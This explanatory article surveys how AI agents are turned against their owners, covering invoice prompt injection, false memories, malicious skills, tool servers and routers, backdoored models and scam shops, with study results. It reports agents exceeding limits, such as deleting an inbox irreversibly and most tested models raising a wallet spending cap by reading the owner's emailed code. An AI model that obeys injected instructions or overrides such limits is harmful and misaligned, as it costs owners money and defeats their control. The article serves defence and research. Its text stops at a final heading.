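# AI agents turned against their owners: fraud, data leaks and who pays for the losses

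## What does it mean for an AI agent to betray its owner?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a database or a payment service. It can book a flight, for example, rather than just suggest one as a chatbot would. To do this kind of work, it needs access to passwords, mailboxes, customer records and, lately, money, which people used to keep to themselves or entrust only to staff. An agent's owner is the person or firm it acts for, whether or not they built it.

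An AI agent betrays its owner when access that the owner granted for their own benefit works against them instead. The word is figurative and does not require the software to have motives. A stranger may have taken control of the agent, the agent may have botched the job without any interference, or its supplier may have set it up to put the supplier's interests first.

### How an agent works and what it can reach

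The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes agents as systems that sense, decide and act, which separates them from chatbots, whose work mostly ends with a reply. An agent runs a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, in a loop. Software around the model gives it the owner's instructions, a list of the tools it may use and any material the task requires. The model then writes a request, such as to open a message or look up an account. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or stops to ask a person.

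Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one task to the next, and some can start other agents to handle parts of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes both features. It also lists an agent's permissions among its basic parts, alongside the model. This is sensible because permissions can determine whether the same model is harmless or ruinous.

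Those permissions depend on what the owner connects. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, reads mail and, if the user allows it, sends mail. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, can read email, manage calendars, deploy code and execute shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), according to Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Agents used by firms can also have access to other people's accounts. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer-support agent retrieves account information and works alongside agents that handle billing and refunds.

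Most of this access depends on credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service that the holder may act. Meta keeps them in secure storage, so that Muse can use a password without seeing it. This makes the password harder to steal but protects the account less, because someone who controls the agent's instructions can make it use the password without reading it themselves.

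### An invoice for £900

In December 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a hypothetical case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* A microbusiness lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails the agent an invoice for, say, £900. The invoice contains hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them and pays the fraudster. The owner has not clicked on a malicious link or personally approved the payment.

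Security specialists call the fraudster's technique prompt injection. An attacker places text where an AI system will read it, and the system treats the text as an instruction.

Several parties have a stake in the missing £900. The microbusiness is the owner. The developer built the model or the agent product, which may come from two different companies. Tool providers run the services the agent uses, such as the mail host or the accounting package. The bank moves the money. If the fraudster copied a genuine invoice, a real supplier is still waiting to be paid, and if the agent also holds customer records, the owner's customers could also be harmed. The attacker may be out of reach by the time anyone notices. UK payment rules do not clearly determine which of the other parties bears the loss.

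Real products can involve just as many companies. *You don’t want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that users can link bank accounts to Meta's agent, Muse, through Plaid, a financial technology company. The agent can pay for purchases through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. So Meta, Plaid, Stripe, a bank and a merchant may all be involved in one person's shopping.

### The confused deputy

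Computer security had a name for the agent's problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record which language features people used. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

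The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler getting its authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to keep the two apart. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The invoice agent closely fits this description. Its owner gave it authority to pay bills, and it uses that authority to carry out an instruction in the fraudster's invoice.

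Hardy's compiler could be repaired by replacing file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A customer could then direct output only to files for which the customer held a token. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get a comparable repair, because they process instructions and the material they read as a single run of text. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful attack is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools.

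By that standard, the microbusiness has more than £900 at risk. Unless something outside the model checks the payee or counts the payments, a stranger can keep making payments of up to £1,000 each at the business's expense until someone notices.

People may not suspect a hijacked agent for some time, because it still has everything that marks it as genuine. The bank sees the right credentials, the right account and an amount of the usual size. A colleague who gets an email from a hijacked mail agent sees the right address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a corporate example in which a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit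 logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, the security term for an employee who abuses a position of trust.

The attacker can also be an actual insider. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority over those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

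Better identification of agents would solve only part of this. Hong reported that Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing a standard called Poppy, meant to let a personal agent identify itself to a company and show that it has the customer's permission. That would help a bank tell a customer's agent from an impostor. But a hijacked agent is still the customer's own agent, so it would presumably pass the check.

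### Harm without a hijacker

An agent can harm its owner without any attacker. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab. Li notes that the deletion was immediate and irreversible, and that it was hard afterwards to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. An agent can also follow its instructions too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

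An AI agent that trades its owner's money can be right about the market's direction most of the time and still ruin its owner through ordinary bad judgement. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, described a test by researchers at the investment firm Elm Wealth. They showed four AI models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and had them place simulated trades without knowing what the markets did next. Claude beat human players in 76% of sessions, but the models' stock positions averaged 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of a little over 8% wipes out all the capital, and the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

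In other cases the agent works as designed, but the design favours somebody else. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a person asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical machines, but the platform that runs the agent has told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. That instruction is in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see and that the model ranks above the user's own. The user gets a phonograph within budget and may never learn that a cheaper one was on offer. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would treat this as a breach of loyalty. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the Competition and Markets Authority likewise warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It lists errors separately, as something that even faithful agents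 can make.

In all these cases, the owner may just see a wrong amount on a bank statement. The causes still need to be separated, because a defence against fraudsters doesn't protect the owner from a platform's secret preferences, and an agent whose platform gave it honest instructions can still delete an inbox.

Agents that criminals run themselves do not betray their owners. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them, according to Hong. Those agents served their operators well, using access the operators could steal rather than access the victims had entrusted to them.

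Bad advice from a chatbot doesn't quite count as betrayal either. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters set up copies of its website, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers, according to RUSI. The shoppers still decided whether to pay, but an agent with a payment card can pay without leaving that decision to them.

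### What agents may now do with money

Services differ in how much they still require a person to approve what an agent does. Muse, which Meta began rolling out in the US in September 2026, can check out with a one-time card number that hides the real one, and Meta has it ask the person before it makes a purchase or sends an email. In Germany, Scalable Capital (2026), a bank with more than a million customers and over €60 billion on its platform, opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants on 25 August. Customers can have an assistant prepare trades, but they must approve each one, and they can withdraw money only through the bank's own app or website. The bank also states that anything the assistants do is at the investor's own risk.

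Other firms let agents do more. The US broker Robinhood lets customers create agents that trade on their own, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026). Robinhood confines these agents to a separate account, according to *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, from the payments news site PYMNTS. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let assistants trade and pay from customers' accounts since June 2026, within limits each customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

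By October, in contrast, four of the biggest American banks were turning away agents that log in with a customer's details. Their position, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), was that outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own. In November JPMorgan Chase also began blocking agents from shopping with card details that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

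Actual use of AI agents is still small, at least in shopping. The department store John Lewis reported a figure of 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier, but accounts differ on what it measures. RUSI describes it as the share of searches that come from AI agents, while The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) describes it as the share of customers who search for products with tools like ChatGPT. Neither description covers purchases. Manic (2026) reported in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

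Bill payment by agents is at a similarly early stage. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reported in November that agents have started to settle invoices inside suppliers' web portals, but small businesses showed more interest in having AI track their bills than in having it pay them.

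## How does an outsider take control of someone else's agent?

An agent's next step depends on the text its model receives, which includes the owner's instructions, stored memories and the results of earlier steps. An outsider who can add to that text can steer the agent. Other attackers tamper with the agent's tools, its model or its connection to the model, and some log in as the owner.

### Instructions in the material an agent reads

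The hidden instructions in RUSI's invoice example are an indirect prompt injection, which means that an attacker leaves them in an email, a web page or a file for the agent to open. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the owner's computer. Anyone who can email a mail agent, or post a review on a page that a shopping agent visits, can try it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a series of security tests on agents, found that this method required fewer resources and was more resilient than typing instructions to the agent directly.

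The loop goes wrong when the software adds the material it opened to the model's input, because the model reads it in the same run of text as the owner's request, as David C pointed out. The software can label it as outside material, but the label is just more text, and training can only make the model more likely to follow the label. Databases once had a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by sending commands and customer data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data could run as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

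*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Developers have trained models to give trusted instructions more weight than other text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and researchers have mostly tested it on models alone rather than on working agents.

The owner may not notice the attack, even after checking the page that the agent read. Researchers confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI agents in web data, and just over half were in HTTP headers, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). A server sends these headers along with a page, but a browser doesn't display them. Instructions in the headers reach the model only if the agent's software passes the headers on.

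### Can anyone remove prompt injection altogether?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data would not solve prompt injection even if it were possible. Suppose an email asks an agent to refund a trip and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a claim rather than a hidden command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true. The agent will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores such claims and pay fraudsters if it accepts them.

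Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. Under the theory, passing on information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it may be shared. An attacker succeeds by faking one of these facts, most often the owner's permission.

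They also give a short proof. A refund request can look identical to the agent whether the department head approved it or a fraudster invented the approval. Since the agent has the same evidence in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability *p* and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can only lower one by raising the other.

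This proof applies beyond language models. A human bookkeeper with only the email to go on would face the same trade-off, and so would a more capable model, because the email doesn't provide enough evidence to avoid it.

But a bookkeeper can phone the department head. The proof covers only claims that the agent can't check, and an agent could use a signed message, a company record or a question to the owner to tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that uncheckable claims will always exist, but they argue that attackers can keep inventing new kinds of claims, while each check covers only some of them. This is convincing for an agent that handles any email its owner receives, but much less so for one that only pays invoices, because a fraudster who wants the money has to change the payee's account, and software can check the account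 every time.

To support the argument, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails, identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to act. Two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filters detect the typical wording of an attack, which these emails didn't contain.

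Training against prompt injection didn't help either, and in one respect made things worse. When the user had asked only for a summary and the email claimed authority, an ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorised reply in 54.0% of cases. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, did so in 88.2%. On a separate set of more obvious attacks, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model, leaving owners unaware of more attacks.

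In the most striking test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model, trying to make it send a message its user had not authorised. The attacking model could try up to 15 times in each of three runs per scenario, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails, before the model refined them, had succeeded in 0.67%. Most often, the model forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread. The same emails also worked on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

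The 96.7% comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and got feedback after each failed attempt, and the assistant could not check who had written the quoted message. The user's task also didn't require sending email, so software that switched off the send tool for that task would have stopped every attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to this kind of isolation because it would also stop an agent from acting on genuine approvals.

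Some of these failures look fixable. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task that the user had authorised and to message an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

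A second proof, by Bhatt and colleagues, concerns defences that wrap around a model without making it less useful. Vaughan (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Impossibility*, reports that they checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Vaughan takes the two proofs together to mean that nobody can fully solve prompt injection. That conclusion is broader than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, which holds only where the agent can't verify a claim.

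Controls outside the model can provably block unsafe actions, though they currently appear costly, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with the points above, because a rule that forbids payments to new accounts works however good the fraudster's story is. The rule ignores the story, so it also blocks payments to an honest supplier who has changed banks.

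### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent with a lasting memory can keep following an attacker's instructions long after it read them. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, studies this in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it manage more than $25 million. ElizaOS saves the conversations of all its users on all platforms in one database, then feeds recent and relevant entries back to the model without checking where they came from.

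To exploit this, an attacker sends the bot a message on Discord, a chat service. The message is mostly a made-up conversation in which the bot has agreed to send all transfers to the attacker's account, but it ends with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answers the question and saves the whole message. Later, a different person asks the bot on X to send a small sum to someone, and the software adds the false conversation to the model's input along with the request. In the researchers' demonstration, the bot then sent the money to the attacker's account. The demonstration used a test network, so nobody lost anything.

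The victim never saw the Discord message, and at a glance the bot's reply there was about flowers. In this demonstration, the bot did name the wrong account when it confirmed the transfer on X. A careful user could have noticed this but couldn't have undone the transfer, because blockchain transfers are irreversible.

An attacker could write false entries directly into the database, but this is harder because it requires a break-in. In a test in the 2025 version of *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, such an entry redirected a transfer on another test network.

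To measure how often models follow false memories, the researchers built a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. On the tasks with several steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models tested, almost never followed an ordinary prompt injection but followed a false memory in 55.1% of cases. The researchers put the false memories straight into the model's input, so the 55.1% doesn't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get the agent to save one. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones did better, so current models may resist more.

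The researchers told the models to treat retrieved text as data, or to ask the user before any financial transaction. These defences worked against ordinary injection but did much less here. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a plain-language account from Princeton, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that asking helped so little because the bot requested permission but kept the attacker's address as the default. The user then approved a payment they wanted to make, but to the wrong account.

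The three detection programs tested also performed poorly. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed around half of the false memories. DataSentinel was barely better than no detector, and it raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. Patlan and colleagues suspect that the detectors look for new orders, whereas a false memory reads like an old order that the agent has already accepted.

Extra training worked far better than warnings in the prompt, which had only reduced the attack success rate to 55.4%. Training Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on a mix of ordinary tasks and tasks with false memories cut the rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model also got slightly better at ordinary tasks. But the test covered just 31 single-step tasks, with attacks similar to those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training would presumably try something else.

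### Malicious skills and tool servers

Owners often add abilities to an agent through skills and tool servers. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that connects the agent to a service such as Gmail or a company database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Somebody who publishes a malicious tool server can control both the tool descriptions that the model reads and code that runs on the owner's computer. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, developers should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, according to *SoK* (2026).

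Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, documents a large campaign of this kind in *AgentBaiting* (2026). It found about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. The attackers copied real projects and used account names that differed from those of real developers by as little as one character. The fakes also appeared more than 600 times in public directories of agent tools. Anyone who followed the installation instructions got SmartLoader, which installs another program that steals passwords and open browser login sessions.

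Island's researchers then tested whether AI systems would find these projects without a link. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a free skill and instructions for installing it. In one run, it recommended a genuine project but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the attacker's instructions to run the file even if a security warning appeared. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the project. Gemini and ChatGPT each put a malicious project first when the researchers asked for a free Walmart MCP server.

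In these tests, the AI systems gave the instructions to a person, who would still have had to run the file. So the attacker would have infected the owner's computer through the agent's bad advice, without taking over the agent. An agent with permission to install software could run the file itself. Island also measured more than 14 million downloads, but these came from about 200 projects across the whole campaign, much of which had nothing to do with AI. A download also doesn't necessarily mean an infection.

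Other malicious skills target the agent's own files. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* describes a supposed weather tool that read the bot's configuration file and sent its contents to an outside address. Two other skills otherwise worked but contained a hidden backdoor that gave an attacker remote access during normal use, so an agent's owner would have little reason to investigate them.

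A single malicious skill in a shared directory can spread to every agent that automatically installs skills from it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

### Services between an agent and its model

Many agents reach model companies through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more companies and sends the replies back. Routers can be cheaper, give access to many models with one account and work in places where a model company doesn't offer its service. They can also read everything that passes through, including passwords in files the agent has opened. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the traffic only on its way to and from the router.

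The attack happens after the model writes its request and before the agent's software carries it out. For example, a malicious router can replace the address in an installation command so that the agent installs the attacker's program. A better model would not prevent this, because the model's original request was fine.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. They ran a coding agent through each one in an isolated environment and watched what its commands did. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. The counts of nine and 17 total 26, but not all of those routers altered traffic, since a router can steal a credential just by reading it.

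A quick trial would have shown nothing wrong with two of the nine. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, according to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The other attacked only agents that seemed to be running commands without human approval, on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. The researchers may have missed others like them. About 2% of the sample altered commands, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out services for large companies.

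An owner has almost no way to notice when a router replaces a model's reply. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an agent can't tell from the outside whether it has received the model's exact reply or a substitute. Liu and colleagues tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found none that checked for substitutes. They also found no major model company that signs its replies in a way that would make such a check possible.

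A person who approves each command might still notice one that looks odd. To find out what passes through weakly protected routers, Liu and colleagues set up some of their own as decoys. Other operators began sending their customers' traffic through these decoys, and the customers had no way of knowing. Of the 440 coding sessions they observed, 401 were already running commands without asking anyone for approval. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) likewise reports that these attacks work particularly well in the most autonomous mode.

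### Models poisoned during training

An attacker can also corrupt a model before the owner uses it. The attacker can slip examples into the training data to create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase. Every step the agent takes then depends on a compromised model. An attacker can spread a backdoored agent model by publishing it on a site like Hugging Face, where developers share models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists this among the risks in an agent's supply chain.

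A large model's training data may not drown out a few bad examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) cites a paper by Souly and colleagues titled *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. The title means that the attacker's work hardly grows with the size of the model. To steal from a particular owner, the attacker would also need the backdoor to survive any later training and the trigger to appear while the agent had access to something valuable.

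The owner can't detect a backdoor through normal use, because the agent behaves well until the trigger appears. A backdoor is also harder to remove than a false memory, because the owner can delete a false memory from the database but has to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

### Theft of the control panel

The simplest route is to log in as the owner. AIXBT, an agent that posts cryptocurrency analysis on X, had its own wallet. On 18 March 2025, at about 2 a.m. UTC, an attacker got into the dashboard that AIXBT's team used to instruct it. The attacker queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer money, and it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, according to *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post from the AI company Ultra Lab.

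This attack exploited weak access control on the dashboard, though some people would call it prompt injection. The agent's loop worked as intended, but the false orders arrived through the channel for real ones, so even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have obeyed them. Ultra Lab, which makes a tool that scans prompts for missing defences, acknowledges that the tool would have been irrelevant here.

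AIXBT's owners quickly noticed the theft of $106,200. They announced it the next day, moved to new servers and changed their access keys, but the attacker already had the money.

### How the routes compare

The costs below are rough judgements based on what each attack requires.

| Route | Attacker's cost | Reach | Visibility to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Low: an email, a web page or a file | Any agent that opens the material | Often poor: the text may not show on the page, and the agent's action may look normal |
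| False memory | Low if strangers can message the agent, higher if the attacker must break into its database | Everyone who shares the memory, until somebody deletes the entry | Poor: the false entry may come from another person's chat on another platform |
| Malicious skill or tool server | Moderate: a convincing fake project | Everyone who installs it | Fair before installation if someone inspects the files, poor afterwards if the tool works |
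| Malicious router | Moderate: a service that people choose to use | All agents whose traffic passes through it | Very poor: the owner can't compare the reply with the original, and copying passwords leaves the traffic unchanged |
| Poisoned model | Moderate for a model shared online, probably high for a major company's model | Everyone who uses the model, if the trigger appears | Very poor until the trigger appears |
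| Stolen control panel | Varies: one working login | Every agent that the panel controls | Good, but usually only after the loss |

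## How does a hijacked agent steal money, and how often does it work?

An agent usually makes a payment in five steps. It searches for what the owner wants, chooses a seller or payee, retrieves a credential such as a card number, asks the owner to confirm if it has to, and settles the payment. A thief who has hijacked the agent can interfere at any step, but may also be able to steal without hijacking it by setting up a convincing fake shop.

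### Search and the choice of payee

A fake shop that appears in an AI system's search results can win a sale before any payment controls apply. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that it had asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT listed products, prices and links, and some of the links led to fake shops, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The fake shops offered discounts of up to 80%, and their web addresses added words like "official" or "London" to the brand's name. Russell & Bromley's own website had closed, but customers were still searching for the brand, as RUSI notes.

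AI recommendations brought hundreds of visitors a day to online shops that took payment for goods that never arrived, according to National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. The number of visitors who lost money is unknown.

National Trading Standards blamed "poisoning" of the model's training data. But ChatGPT may have found the shops through a web search, in which case the fraudsters needed only a convincing website. OpenAI responded by removing the shops from its search index, which would have helped little if the model had learned their addresses in training.

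Chatbots recommend risky shops for other brands too. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops, including impersonators and sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

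In all these cases, a person still had to decide whether to buy. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent makes that decision. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own machines and sent agents to them on ordinary errands, such as booking a rental. The sites relied on tricks meant for people rather than on prompt injection. Each site showed a sign of fraud before the agent could pay or hand over any details. The researchers had to add that sign to about half the sites, partly because some frauds become apparent only after the victim has paid.

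Across the six models, the scam's success rate ranged from 11% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the six were smaller, cheaper models, so their companies' best models might do better.

When asked whether each site was a scam, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of the fakes. While carrying out a task, however, some agents noticed suspicious terms and carried on, as if the owner's request authorised whatever the website demanded. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private landlord, although the site stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rental. A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive, but they also completed fewer purchases on genuine sites.

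The agents were also more likely to pay than to reveal passwords or wallet details. This may be because a payment is a normal part of shopping, while a request for wallet details usually isn't.

An invoice names the payee, so to steal from an agent that pays invoices, a hijacker only has to change the account number, as in the £900 example. This works only if the agent is free to choose recipients, which RUSI distinguishes from permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details.

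### Credentials

A hijacked agent can use any card or password it already holds, and it can sometimes obtain new ones. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an assistant that had a browser and access to its owner's email, and whose only task was to summarise the inbox.

The researchers sent the assistant an email that seemed to come from its owner and asked it to buy a phone charger on Amazon. In further emails a few seconds apart, they confirmed the purchase, claimed that the owner had forgotten the Amazon password, and asked the assistant to reset it to one they had chosen. In one run, an assistant using DeepSeek V4 Pro first reported that it had no password and couldn't continue. After the next emails, it clicked "Forgot password?", read the code that Amazon sent to the inbox, and set the new password. An attacker could then have logged in and shopped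 with any card saved to the account.

The researchers published this run as an example of a successful attack, so it doesn't indicate how often the attack works. But it shows that an agent with access to a mailbox may be able to get into accounts that the owner never connected to it, because many services let anyone who can read the owner's email reset the password.

### Confirmation and settlement

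Many services ask the owner to confirm a purchase, but this helps only if the owner sees what the agent is about to buy. Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a hypothetical shopping agent that looks for discounts on a website, where hidden instructions make it add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the basket. If the confirmation screen shows only the total, the owner may mistake the extra $100 for tax and fees and approve the purchase. Even a digitally signed record would then show that the owner approved the gift card.

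Breckenridge and colleagues prove a more general limit. No procedure can guarantee that the owner approved a payment if every message between the owner and the payment service passes through a computer that the agent controls, and the owner starts with no secret that the agent lacks. The agent sees everything the owner sees, so it can work out what the owner would send to approve the payment and send that itself. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the agent fully controls the computer and uses it against the owner. But a confirmation code sent by email adds little protection if the agent can read the mailbox.

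The payment method largely determines whether anyone can undo a theft. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studied agents that automatically buy services through payment systems where settled payments cannot be reversed. On systems that allow refunds, the owner's claim depends on payment rules that lawmakers wrote with human payers in mind.

Some newer payment systems leave out the confirmation step. *SoK* describes x402, a protocol that Coinbase started. When an agent requests a paid service, the website replies with a bill that software can read. The agent pays it and repeats the request, with no person involved. On another platform, agents reportedly paid each other an unaudited total of more than $3 million without escrow, which would have held the money until the buyer received the work.

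A seller can exploit such a system without hijacking anything. *Agentic Commerce Bench* gives the example of a real company that delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price. Checks on the seller's identity can't catch this, because the seller is who it claims to be.

### Nine of ten models lifted a spending cap

A spending cap limits the damage if every other safeguard fails, unless the agent can raise it. Breckenridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale tested this with an agent wallet from Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. Raising the wallet's cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave agents access to the wallet and the inbox, and asked them to pay invoices totaling more than the cap. The instructions didn't mention the cap or the codes.

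Nine of the ten models raised the cap in at least one of 20 runs by starting the change, finding the code in the inbox and entering it. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried. It paid invoices up to the cap and reported the rest to the user.

The agents in this test overrode a limit to pay invoices that the user wanted paid. Nobody tricked them, although PYMNTS reported the result under the headline *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The override wasn't theft, but it was a serious failure of control, because the limit may not hold when the owner needs it.

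The nine-in-ten figure also includes any model that raised the cap at least once, even if it didn't do so in most runs. A model that raises the cap in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The researchers found that the behaviour varied from run to run and didn't clearly depend on how capable the model was. An owner could therefore use an agent for weeks and wrongly conclude that it never raises the cap.

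In a second test, the inbox also contained an attacker's email encouraging the agent to raise the cap, and seven of the ten models did so. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often than they had without the attack, because they identified the email as a likely injection and left the decision to the user.

The third test did involve theft. The agent was asked only to summarise the inbox, but an attacker posing as the user sent several emails asking for a payment of 0.02 USDC, or about two cents. Because the attacker couldn't see the agent's replies, the later emails answered questions it might ask. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker at least once. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did so often, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash once. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

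In these attacks, the researchers sent every model the same emails, which they had refined to work on as many models as possible. An attacker who knew which model a victim used could probably succeed more often. But the attack only works if the agent can reach both the wallet and the inbox that receives the wallet's codes. After the researchers reported the problem in September, Circle added a warning against that combination to its documentation, though owners still have to keep the two apart themselves.

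### Tests on other financial tasks

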